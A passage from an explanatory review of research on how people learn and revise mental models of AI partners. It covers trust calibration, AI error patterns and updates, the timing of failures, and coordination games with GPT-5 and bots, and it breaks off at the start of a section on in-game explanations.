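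| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first ten trials | Participants' accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People improved in every version, although a perfect observer would have scored 97%. To describe how they learned, Li and Steyvers used log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has log-odds of about 2.2 and 10% of about −2.2. Their model is:

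*log-odds that the person gives the AI* = *b* + *w* × *log-odds of the AI's reported confidence*

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is the weight she gives the AI's confidence score. If *b* is 0 and *w* is 1, she takes the score at face value. If *w* is negative, she treats high confidence as a bad sign. On average, people started with a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69, so they gave the AI a 65% chance of being right when it reported 50% confidence, and an 89% chance when it reported 90%.

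After each trial, the person's error is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the chance she had given the AI. The model then adjusts both numbers:

*new b* = *b* + *α*<sub>b</sub> × *error*

*new w* = *w* + *α*<sub>w</sub> × *error* × *log-odds of the AI's reported confidence*

Each learning rate, *α*, can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong. Suppose the overconfident AI reports 90% confidence and is wrong. The person had given it an 89% chance of being right, so her error is −0.89. For that version, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*, so *b* falls to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59. The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, she will give it an 82% chance of being right.

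With the overconfident AI, people's baseline trust changed more after wrong answers (a rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29), but *w* changed far more after right answers (0.55) than after wrong ones (0.05). With the underconfident AI, baseline trust changed more after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14), and *w* changed far more after wrong answers (0.49) than after right ones (0.04). The rates were more even in the standard and reversed versions.

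Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the most informative outcomes. This is easy to see for *w*, because the overconfident AI usually gave its wrong answers with confidence of about 50%. That level of confidence has log-odds of about zero, so participants could learn very little from those answers about what high or low confidence meant. But participants could not have known at the start which version of the AI they had, so the unequal rates may describe how their learning turned out rather than a strategy. The model's predictions matched 75% of people's individual judgements, so other explanations are possible.

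The reversed AI was much harder to learn than the other versions. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who had it were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% of the people who had each of the other versions. The people who did learn it ended with an average *w* of −2.15, so they had learned to treat high confidence as a sign of error. Their learning rate for *w* after a wrong answer was 0.50, compared with 0.015 for the people who failed to learn it.

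Those who failed began, like everyone else, by assuming that high confidence was a good sign. They ended with an average *w* of 0.01, which means they were almost ignoring the confidence score. They had given up their false belief but had not learned that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. A Passcode player could get stuck the same way if she stopped expecting synonyms from WordBot and decided that its hints were random.

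## Whether repeated anomalies force revision

The Passcode study concludes that people tend to revise their mental models in the face of anomalies, but leaves open how many anomalies it takes. A fifth strange hint is harder to dismiss than the first, and repetition can overturn a player's theory of the AI if she can think of another theory that explains the anomalies better. Otherwise, it may only lower her opinion of the AI.

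### Why a running score is not enough

If players tracked only how often the AI's hints are good, the first anomaly would change their estimate the most. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, a player who starts at 80%, with a prior as strong as ten past hints, would fall to 73%, 67% and then 62% after three bad hints in a row. Each drop is smaller than the last because her estimate rests on more hints and she has also come to expect bad ones. A delta rule has the same effect, since each bad hint lowers the estimate by a fixed share of its current value.

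Repeated failures also become less surprising. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their reported belief when an outcome was further from what they expected, so a player who has already lowered her expectations has less reason to react to the next failure. People changed their reports after 36% to 37% of the first three outcomes in a task and after about 29% to 33% of later ones. But those outcomes included successes as well as failures, so the decline doesn't isolate the effect of repeated failures.

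A player's reports can jump suddenly without a change in her theory if she reports only large changes in her belief. Biswas and colleagues compared 18 models of how people's reports changed over ten trials. A model with such a reporting threshold fit best for 2.6% of the 656 sequences they could classify. A "changepoint" model, in which people respond to outcomes differently before and after some trial, fit best for 15.4%, second only to a model in which reports never change (34.0%). The changepoint result is weak evidence that people suddenly adopt a new theory, because the change could be towards responding less. The model also had the advantage of predicting each report from the person's actual previous report, while many of the other models predicted all ten from the starting belief.

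The students who sorted ships with an automated aid could also change their estimates abruptly, by switching from a running estimate that updated slowly to one that updated quickly after two failures in a row. But even a player whose estimate of the AI drops from 80% to 34% has learned only that its hints are worse than she thought, which gives her no reason to think of "day" when the hint is "night".

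### When one theory replaces another

A player can also have a theory of how the AI chooses its hints and give it up for another. In a constructed example, she starts by favouring "synonyms only" over "synonyms and antonyms" by 20 to 1. Under "synonyms only", an antonym has a probability of 0.01, which allows for an occasional slip. Under "synonyms and antonyms", it has a probability of 0.11, which is WordBot's actual rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing theories against evidence, gives her new odds after each hint:

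*new odds* = *old odds* × (*probability of the hint under "synonyms only"* / *its probability under "synonyms and antonyms"*)

An antonym has a probability of 0.01 under "synonyms only" and 0.11 under "synonyms and antonyms", a ratio of 1/11. One antonym therefore cuts the odds for "synonyms only" from 20 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1, and a second shifts them to 6 to 1 for "synonyms and antonyms". Any other hint has a probability of 0.99 under "synonyms only" and 0.89 under "synonyms and antonyms", so it slightly favours "synonyms only". Eight such hints reduce the 6 to 1 odds to about 2.6 to 1.

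| Hints seen | Odds | Probability of "synonyms and antonyms" | Chance that the next hint is an antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 to 1 for "synonyms only" | 5% | 1.5% |
| One antonym | 1.8 to 1 for "synonyms only" | 35% | 4.5% |
| Two antonyms | 6 to 1 for "synonyms and antonyms" | 86% | 10% |
| Three antonyms | 67 to 1 for "synonyms and antonyms" | 99% | 11% |
| Two antonyms and eight other hints | 2.6 to 1 for "synonyms and antonyms" | 72% | 8% |

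The first antonym raises the probability of the new theory by about 31 percentage points, the second by 50 and the third by 13. Unlike the player who only kept score, this player changes her mind most at the second anomaly. All three antonyms are equally strong evidence, because each multiplies the odds of the new theory by 11. The second has the largest effect because she is close to undecided when she sees it.

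The surer she was at first, the more repeats she needs. If she had favoured "synonyms only" by 2 to 1, a single antonym would have moved her to 5.5 to 1 in favour of the other theory, and a repeat would have added little. At 1,000 to 1, she would have needed three antonyms to favour the other theory even slightly. Repeated anomalies therefore matter most for players who are confident in a wrong theory.

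Bayes' rule gives the same result whether the two antonyms come one after the other or eight hints apart. The gap might matter to a real player, though, because she could forget the first antonym before she sees the second.

The calculation also assumes that she has thought of "synonyms and antonyms" from the start. If she hasn't, she can't move towards it, however many antonyms she sees. She might instead compare "synonyms only" with the theory that one hint in nine is bad. If she sees antonyms as bad hints, the numbers are almost the same, and after two antonyms she will abandon "synonyms only" and conclude that the AI is unreliable, which won't help her interpret the next hint.

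### Surprise, frequency and regularity

Whether anomalies lead to a useful revision depends on how surprising, frequent and regular they are, and people often confuse these properties. An anomaly is surprising if the player thought it very unlikely. Anomalies are frequent if they make up a large share of the AI's moves, and regular if they have something in common that would let the player predict the next one.

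Suppose two of an AI's ten hints baffle a player. They might be "hectic" for "calm" and "sour" for "sweet", or "plant" for "paris" and "give" for "marriage". The two pairs are equally frequent and may be equally surprising. But the first pair follows a rule, using opposites as hints, that will help her with later hints, while she learns little from the second except that the AI sometimes gives bad hints.

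An anomaly is persistent only if the same kind of anomaly recurs, so an experiment that only adds more errors may not test persistence at all. The player also has to notice what the anomalies have in common, which is easier when they involve opposites than when, say, the AI tends to give worse hints for words with two meanings.

Surprise depends on the player as well as the AI. Once a player has learned that the AI gives antonyms, they are no longer anomalies to her, even if they are still infrequent. A researcher can therefore control how many antonyms each player sees, but not how many surprise her. Simply counting surprises and looking for a link with revision can be misleading, because players who revise early stop being surprised, and those with the most surprises may have learned the least.

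### More errors, lower bids

In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, which was not a game, 577 participants saw the AI tool fail on one, three or five of ten diagrams. They then bid to use it on new diagrams, where each success was worth 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

The bids fell by much less than the tool's success rate. Someone who expected the tool to do as well on the new diagrams as it had in the demonstration should have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was 6 cents. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so their bids may also have reflected doubts about whether they could do it well. There was no sign that people suddenly abandoned the tool after a certain number of errors.

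The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, and expected this difference to grow after several errors, because a repeated oddity would be easier to notice. Neither happened. The difference was about 2 cents after one error and 1 cent after several, and errors on easy diagrams had no significant effect overall. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

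This experiment did not vary the persistence of errors separately from their frequency. People who saw five errors saw both a less accurate tool and a more persistent pattern, so either could explain their lower bids. Nobody saw the same number of errors scattered at random. In every version, the errors fell on the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and they came close together because the diagrams ran roughly from easiest to hardest or the reverse.

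Bids also measure reliance, so two people could each bid 21 cents for different reasons. One might think the tool fails half the time on any task, while the other thinks it fails at simple diagrams and expects to get one. Errors on easy diagrams made people rate AI as less useful than errors on hard ones did, even though the bids barely differed. But those ratings were about AI in general, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", so they don't measure what people had learned about this tool either.

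Anthis and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why the type of error made so little difference to bids. A tool's pattern of strengths and weaknesses can differ from what people expect and still be easy for them to see. People rely on calculators without hesitation because they know what calculators can do, even though calculators are nothing like people. Similarly, errors on easy diagrams may have been unexpected but no harder to learn than errors on hard ones. The researchers propose a follow-up in which some errors are random or depend on something obscure, such as unusual characters in the labels, and they expect these to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do.

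### Learning where Marvin goes wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an older set of experiments that did vary how regular an AI's errors were. Mechanical Turk workers played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, an AI called Marvin gave a recommendation. Players could accept it, which earned them 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button to get the correct answer and earn nothing.

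The researchers made the correct answers random, so players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves. Players could do well only by learning Marvin's error boundary, the line between the cases it got right and those it got wrong. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else.

On average, players came closer to the best possible choices as they played. They scored higher when one combination of two features, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two combinations to describe them. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible explanations for each error.

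Bansal and colleagues then made the errors less regular. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, but still always right about those that didn't. Players found this harder, but the share who made the best choice rose over time. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed close to 50%.

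Players saw many errors in this last version, so frequent anomalies are not enough for people to learn an AI's error boundary. But they also had less reason to learn it. When Marvin was always right about objects outside the rule, accepting its opinion on them earned 4 cents each time. When it was wrong about 15% of them, accepting earned only 1 cent on average. Some players may have understood the rule fairly well and still pressed "compute" to avoid the 16-cent penalty. The researchers also hired only 25 workers for each version and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

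Bansal and colleagues describe how one worker learned that Marvin was wrong about small circles. After accepting a wrong answer about a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles. The worker then made three wrong decisions about small blue circles before learning to override Marvin on those too. After one more mistake, on a small red circle, the worker seems to have realised that colour didn't matter, and from then on made the best choice every time.

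This is the clearest example of repeated errors leading to revision. No single error could have shown that only size and shape mattered, because the worker needed examples in both colours to rule out colour. But the worker formed the first, narrower rule after a single mistake. The researchers also chose this case as an illustration and inferred the worker's beliefs from clicks.

Learning that an AI's errors follow a pattern can also protect people's confidence in the rest of what it does, whereas only counting its errors would lower their opinion of it overall. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), a study outside games, researchers told some people about groups of cases in which an AI tended to fail. These people relied on the AI more than others did for cases outside those groups. Cabrera and colleagues think the AI seemed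 more reliable because its errors had become predictable. The descriptions were less successful at helping people correct the AI's errors within those groups.

### When the AI changes

A player may have a correct theory and then find that the AI no longer fits it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, used the assembly-line game to study this. Players had 150 rounds with Marvin. Halfway through, the researchers raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%, in one of three ways:

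- **Same rule.** Marvin's errors followed the same rule as before.
- **No new errors.** Marvin stopped making some of its old errors. For instance, it might have been wrong about blue squares before and only about small blue squares afterwards.
- **New errors.** Marvin was more accurate overall but made errors on objects it used to get right.

Players who met new errors did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, while those whose Marvin made no new errors did better. The new errors were regular and lowered players' scores substantially, and the scores later stabilized, so players seem to have revised their models. While they were learning, they lost more than they gained from Marvin's greater accuracy.

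The results don't show how much participants' old mental model slowed them down. The new rule used three features instead of two, which would have made it harder for anyone to learn. A group that played only with the updated Marvin would have helped separate the difficulty of learning a new rule from the difficulty of giving up an old one.

Such changes also happen outside games. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple program to predict which hospital patients would die, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was more accurate overall but was right on only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. A doctor who had learned when to trust the first version would have run into many new errors after the update.

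How quickly a player abandons a well-tested theory should depend on whether she realises that the AI may have changed. If she assumes that Marvin hasn't changed, 75 rounds of evidence count against any new theory, and it may take many errors to outweigh them. If she knows about an update, she can treat the old rounds as evidence about a different system, and one or two errors might be enough.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this idea. In its experiment, 354 people looked at blurred photographs in which an AI had drawn a box where it predicted a face was, and they could confirm the box or move it. In the first session, the AI was right about 40%, 60% or 80% of the photographs, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that the AI had been updated, and in the second session it was right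 60% of the time. All three groups agreed with it to almost the same extent, with their boxes overlapping the AI's by between 61% and 63% on average.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update. Participants may instead never have relied much on expectations, because they could judge each box by looking at the photograph, whereas Marvin's partners had no way to judge an object themselves. The experiment had no group that saw the AI change without being told, so it can't show that the announcement made the difference.

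### Early and late failures

Under Bayes' rule, two players who see the same hints in a different order end with the same beliefs but hold different ones along the way. In the constructed example, an antonym as the first hint lowers the player's odds for "synonyms only" to 1.8 to 1. If she sees eight other hints first, her odds rise to about 47 to 1, and the antonym then lowers them only to 4.3 to 1. An early anomaly should therefore be more likely than a late one to change how she plays the next few rounds.

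Experiments on the timing of an AI's failures have produced conflicting results, and none of them used a cooperative game. In the first experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, 359 people checked an AI's boxes on 40 photographs. For every group, the AI was right about 24 photographs and wrong about 16. One group saw 12 of the errors in the first half, another saw 12 in the second half, and a third saw 8 in each half. People who saw most of the errors early were slightly less inclined to go along with wrong boxes on difficult photographs. Their final boxes overlapped the AI's wrong ones by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. The three groups gave the AI almost the same ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness, between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7.

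Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a page about research on the timing of AI errors, reports a stronger effect in the same direction. People were more likely to lose trust in an AI that made mistakes early, even if it was accurate afterwards, and tended to forgive later mistakes. But timing may matter less when people have more control over how they use the AI. *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a laboratory study of people using an algorithm's predictions, found that timing had no significant effect once they had this control.

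In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), late errors damaged trust more than early ones. In the experiment, 364 people imagined they were looking for security threats or for images harmful to children, with help from an AI. Out of 14 images, the AI wrongly flagged either none or one, which came first, last or at a random point. Average trust was 3.01 out of 5 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, although the differences between individual conditions were significant only in the security-threat version.

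Participants rated their trust immediately after the last image, so a late error was fresh in their minds and the AI had no chance to make up for it. One participant who saw the error before the correct answers said the AI had gone "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Another dismissed the correct answers that followed an early error, because the AI could still make serious mistakes. Freel and colleagues also cite conflicting results from research on robots. Late failures damaged trust the most in one study, while severe early failures did in another.

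We can learn little about persistence from these results. Freel and colleagues showed each participant at most one error, and Pesenti and colleagues concentrated errors in one half of the task without varying how similar they were. Both studies also mainly measured trust or agreement with the AI, and someone may trust an AI less after a late error without having learned anything about when it goes wrong.

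Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that examined mental models as well as reliance. People who saw an AI do well at first tended to form more accurate mental models of it, but they also relied on it too much. Those who saw errors first tended to underestimate it. This suggests that an early run of anomalies can leave people with a worse model, although participants partly controlled what they saw by choosing which examples to inspect.

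In an actual cooperative game, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, varied how regular a partner was, but not the timing of its unexpected actions. They used a simplified version of The Mind, in which two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play them all in ascending order without communicating. Each player has to judge from the other's silence whether the other holds a lower card. They paired 150 people with automated partners for ten levels. Some partners waited longer the further their card was above the last one played, some also drew conclusions from the person's silence, and some decided at random every second whether to play.

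People adapted to their partners over the game, and did so more than the AI models tested in the same role. But they may not have needed a new theory to do so. A player who already thinks that her partner waits longer with higher cards only has to adjust her estimate of how long the partner waits for each step between cards. This is closer to keeping a running score than to discovering that an AI gives antonyms. Each partner kept to the same type of strategy throughout, so the study didn't test how players respond when a partner whose behavior they have learned to predict starts behaving differently.

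### The case for and against persistence

Repeated anomalies are most useful as evidence against the explanation that an odd move was a glitch. If the AI gives antonyms only by mistake, in 1% of its hints, the chance of exactly three in ten hints is about 1 in 9,000. If it gives them 11% of the time, the chance is about 7%. A player can reasonably blame one antonym on a glitch, but if she blames three, she has to believe that something very unlikely happened or accept that the AI slips more often than she thought. Repetition also gives her several cases to compare, as it did for the worker who learned about small circles. In the university ranking task, people who had to explain the rankings got closer to the true rule than people who just wrote down their thoughts when there were four anomalies, but not when there was one.

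A single anomaly can be enough to force revision if it is clear. A Passcode player who learns that "hectic" was a hint for "calm" can see at once that the AI gives opposites, unless she started out too sure that it wouldn't. Repetition may not help if the anomalies have nothing in common, or if the player can't see what they share. She may then conclude that the AI is unreliable and stop looking for an explanation, which would make it harder for her to learn from later anomalies.

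The evidence suggests that repeated anomalies help a player revise her theory most when she was confident in it, each anomaly is ambiguous by itself, and the anomalies follow a pattern she can find. It does not show that persistent anomalies force revision. Even the narrower claim rests partly on calculations and on experiments designed for other purposes. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on how people work with fallible AI, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

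A direct test would keep the number of surprising hints the same and vary only how they relate to each other. In a game like Passcode, players could get two strange hints in ten rounds. Some would get two antonyms, either in consecutive rounds or far apart, and others would get one antonym and one unrelated word. If persistence matters, players who saw two antonyms should be more likely than the others to think of "day" when the AI later hints "night". Another group, who saw only one strange hint, an antonym, would show whether the second antonym had any effect.

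The researchers would also need to ask players what they believed as the game went on. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes a suitable method. Participants played six games with AI advisers and, after each game, indicated the situations in which they thought each adviser had given bad suggestions. Such answers could show whether a player had found a pattern in the AI's errors or had only lost confidence in the AI, and after which game her view had changed.

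## Why mental models can stay wrong after many rounds

Passcode players who had ten rounds with WordBot understood it no better than players who had five. More rounds help only if they produce evidence against a wrong belief and the player can use that evidence to work out what to believe instead. For instance, someone who assumes that an AI is equally good at every topic will learn nothing about its weak spots from a series of words about food. But people have also struggled to adapt to more capable AI partners in much longer games, even with feedback after every round.

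### Fifty rounds of describing figures

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), students played 50 rounds of a cooperative description game with either another student or the language model GPT-5. The game uses tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. One player, the director, describes a figure in writing, and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out of a set of ten. Both then see the correct figure and the matcher's choice. The players swap roles after each round, and every figure comes up once in each block of ten rounds, so a pair can reuse a description that worked.

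The researchers kept data from 109 students. They also paired GPT-5 with a copy of itself.

| Pair | Accuracy, first ten rounds | Accuracy, last ten rounds | Words per description, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

Mixed pairs' accuracy rose by about 16 points, compared with 12 for the human pairs, but they started much lower and still got about 30% of the figures wrong at the end. Their poor start can't fully explain this, because the AI pairs started almost as badly and reached 86% accuracy in the second block.

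People and GPT-5 described the figures differently. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions used only an analogy, such as "the ice skater". In AI pairs, 5% did, and the rest described shapes, with or without an analogy.

The students seem to have adapted to this somewhat. They wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other students, and they may have used fewer analogies. In the mixed pairs, 24% of all descriptions were analogies. If GPT-5 used as few analogies as it did with its copy, then about 43% of the students' descriptions were analogies, compared with their usual 68%.

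GPT-5 adapted less well to the students. Directors generally reused more of their wording for a figure if the matcher had picked it correctly the last time. GPT-5 did this with its copy, but not significantly with a human matcher. So a student who worked out what one of its descriptions meant couldn't count on seeing that description again.

Jones and colleagues measured coordination, so any conclusion about mental models from their results is an inference. They never asked students to predict what GPT-5 would write or choose, and a student who understood its habits quite well could still have had trouble telling ten similar figures apart. They also didn't tell students what their partner was, but 83% of those who played with GPT-5 guessed correctly that it was an AI. A correct guess was not enough for them to know how to describe a figure so that GPT-5 would find it.

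In a second experiment, with 142 participants, the researchers tested whether GPT-5's style was the problem. In some of the mixed pairs, they instructed GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. For example, it might first describe a figure as a "leaping dancer" followed by a list of shapes, and later as just "leaping dancer". With this prompt, the messages in mixed pairs were no longer than those in human pairs, and GPT-5 reused wording that had worked. These pairs were slightly more accurate than mixed pairs with the ordinary prompt, but human pairs were still far more accurate and reused more of each other's words.

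Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need a "shared interpretative stance", or similar ways of seeing the figures, before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two copies of GPT-5 have this because they share their training and prompt. If the researchers are right, a player can't fix the problem just by noticing that the AI is wordy. She would have to learn which features of a figure it picks out, but when the AI chooses wrongly, she learns only that her last description failed.

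In the second experiment, 59% of the people who had played 50 rounds with the humanlike version of GPT-5 thought their partner was human, compared with 84% of those who had played with a person. The human-AI pairs' frequent mistakes suggested that something was unusual about the partner, but many people evidently didn't take them as a sign that it was an AI.

### When the AI is inconsistent or players stop asking

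What a player learns about her partner is less useful if the partner keeps changing. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar game with GPT-5.2, a large vision-language model (LVLM), which handles images as well as text. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to put pictures of them in the same order. They played four rounds with the same baskets, in a new order each time. They kept the same roles throughout and could chat freely.

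Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 was the director and a person was the matcher, accuracy started at 85% and then fell by about 15 points a round. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept using new words. Remembering which basket a phrase had meant would therefore have helped the matcher less and less. When the person was the director, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and did not improve.

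Some human matchers at first asked GPT-5.2 to clarify its descriptions, then apparently decided that it was a poor communicator and stopped asking. They may have been right, but a player who no longer asks questions misses answers that could show her where the misunderstanding lies.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports the same tendency in a puzzle game with an older model, GPT-4.1. Over time, people corrected fewer misunderstandings and accepted more of what the AI did, and their results got worse. The problem was greater when the person giving directions couldn't see the AI's workspace. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), in that situation the AI rarely asked questions or expressed uncertainty, and its human partner made few attempts to correct it. An error that a player never sees gives her no reason to revise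 her mental model.

Newer models can behave more consistently with the right instructions. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of AI systems in a follow-up study, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*. GPT-5.5 settled on short, stable names for the baskets when told explicitly to shorten and reuse its descriptions, but kept writing long ones when told only to be concise but informative. The follow-up had no human players, and Jones and colleagues' second experiment suggests that short descriptions alone wouldn't make mixed pairs perform as well as human pairs.

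### When a clue may come from a person or an AI

An AI can also make it harder for human teammates to understand each other. In the board game Codenames, one member of each team gives one-word clues, and the others guess which words on the table each clue refers to. Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2024), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cooperative Games*, watched 54 people in ten groups play three rounds each with a language-model assistant helping the clue-givers, then interviewed the groups. The assistant helped players come up with ideas and narrow them down, but it interfered with the mental models that teammates form of how their team thinks.

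One plausible reason is that a guesser can no longer tell whether a clue reflects her friend's thinking or the assistant's. Normally she asks what her friend would have meant by a clue, and if it turns out to be strange, she learns something about her friend. If the clue may have come from the assistant, it is weaker evidence about either of them. The assistant also weakened the social connections between teammates and led many players to question what was in the spirit of the game, which may also have made them read each other less well.

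### Doubting a bot for 50 rounds

Players may also fail to learn because they never give the AI much of a chance. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 Mechanical Turk workers play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner, either a person or a bot. The prisoner's dilemma isn't strictly a cooperative game. The bot used an algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes a partner who keeps defecting. The researchers misled about half of the participants about whether their partner was a person or a bot, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's play.

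Bots were slightly better than people at getting participants to cooperate (46% of the time versus 41%), regardless of how they were labeled. But when a bot was truthfully labeled as a bot, cooperation with it fell by about ten percentage points, which erased its advantage.

Labeling a partner a bot made no significant difference to people's first move. But in the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot, whether it had cooperated or defected so far. The gap lasted for all 50 rounds and did not shrink significantly. The researchers also told another 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this made no difference. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* that people "just stuck to their prejudice".

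It is less clear that these people had a wrong mental model. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues didn't ask participants what they expected the bot to do, and Karpus and colleagues found that many Americans take advantage of an AI they expect to cooperate. Still, participants who cooperated more with the bots tended to earn more, so those trying to exploit a bot had probably misjudged how it would respond.

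The bot's adjustments may have helped to sustain the doubts. S++ has an "aspiration level", the payoff it aims for, which starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation and falls when the partner defects. As this level falls, S++ becomes less likely to work towards mutual cooperation. The level fell further when participants knew they were playing with a bot. A player who expects little from the bot can therefore make it less cooperative by defecting, and then take its behaviour as proof that she was right. WordBot's players couldn't have this effect because it mostly ignored their guesses.

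### More confident but no better informed

Outside games, people can use an AI for days and become more confident in a poor mental model of it. In *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people used AuPair, an internet radio service that picked songs for them and let them adjust its choices. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on how to use it. About half had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it judged that two artists were similar and where it got its descriptions of their music. Everyone then used AuPair at home and returned on the fifth day to answer more questions.

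The researchers tested mental models with six multiple-choice questions about what to do in a given situation, for example to get more music by artists like The Beatles. They scored each person as follows:

*soundness* = sum over the six questions of (*correctness* × *confidence*)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Confidence ranges from 1 to 4, depending on how many answers the person could rule out. Someone who is completely sure scores 24 if always right and −24 if always wrong. A wrong guess lowers the score only slightly.

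People who had the longer lesson scored higher on the first day and were still ahead on the fifth. Neither group's average score changed significantly in between, so the lesson's effect lasted, but several days of use taught people little. Yet the group with the shorter lesson became more confident that they understood AuPair. Their confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the better-informed group's final 5.3.

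People who used AuPair had little chance to discover their mistakes. The system gave no reasons for its choices, and the researchers didn't tell people which of their answers were right. Listeners also can't tell what is wrong with their mental model of the system just from hearing a song they dislike.

The benefits of a better mental model were harder to establish. People who had the longer lesson weren't significantly more satisfied with the music. Those whose scores rose most during the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort, but the rise accounted for only 7% of the differences in how people felt about this. The longer lesson also explained how AuPair responded to each control, which is close to what the questions tested, so it may have improved people's scores more than their general understanding.

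### Reading about the AI or practising with it

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of preparing players for a cooperative game. A player and an AI each fly an aircraft over a map and identify targets. They can also identify the targets' weapons, but only by flying close enough to risk damage. Of the 60 players, 20 read a six-page description of the AI, 20 had a practice round with it, and 20 did neither. All then played four rounds.

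The AI's aircraft could take more damage than the player's, so it made sense to send it after the weapons. Players who had read about the AI or practised with it did this more often, especially in the first two rounds. The others began to catch up later, so they did learn this from experience, but more slowly.

The preparation made no significant difference to scores, which averaged 1,275 points without it, 1,287 after reading and 1,295 after practice. It also made no significant difference on a three-question quiz about what the AI would do next, where players who had read or practised averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the others averaged 1.50. If every question had two possible answers, as at least one did, guessing would also average 1.50. The quiz was too short to detect a modest improvement, but the unprepared players' results give little sign that four rounds of play taught them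 how the AI chose its targets.

The players' interviews suggest that mental models can stay wrong partly because players avoid features they don't understand, and so can't learn about them however many rounds they play. The AI had an automatic mode in which it set its own priorities. Six players who had not practised with it said they hesitated to use this mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to risk experimenting. The players were competing for a bonus, but a practice round let some of them experiment with nothing at stake. Eight of the players who had practised said the automatic mode worked well, compared with two in the other groups.

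Reading the description also had a drawback. Eight players said they needed a round or two before they could use it, and many in that group left all the dangerous work to the AI. This kept their scores steady but stopped them from earning the largest bonuses.

Players' prior knowledge of AI could also mislead them. Among players who had read or practised, those with AI experience got fewer quiz questions right than those without it (1.45 compared with 2.11). Bowers and colleagues suspect that the experienced players applied ideas about other systems that didn't fit this one. The groups were small, however, and among players who had done neither, the experienced ones did better. Players without AI experience often assumed that any AI keeps learning as it is used, as one of the iNNk pairs did.

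### Explanations during the game

An AI that explains itself gives players evidence in every round, but that evidence may not address what they have misunderstood. Weitz, Vanderlyn and colleagues (2021), in *It's our fault!*, tested this with a puzzle game set on an imaginary spaceship. Only the player could see the puzzles and only a dialogue system had the instructions, so the two had to cooperate by text chat. The system gave a reason with each instruction, such as the colour of the previous switch. The researchers also made it act on a wrong assumption in three of the four puzzles.

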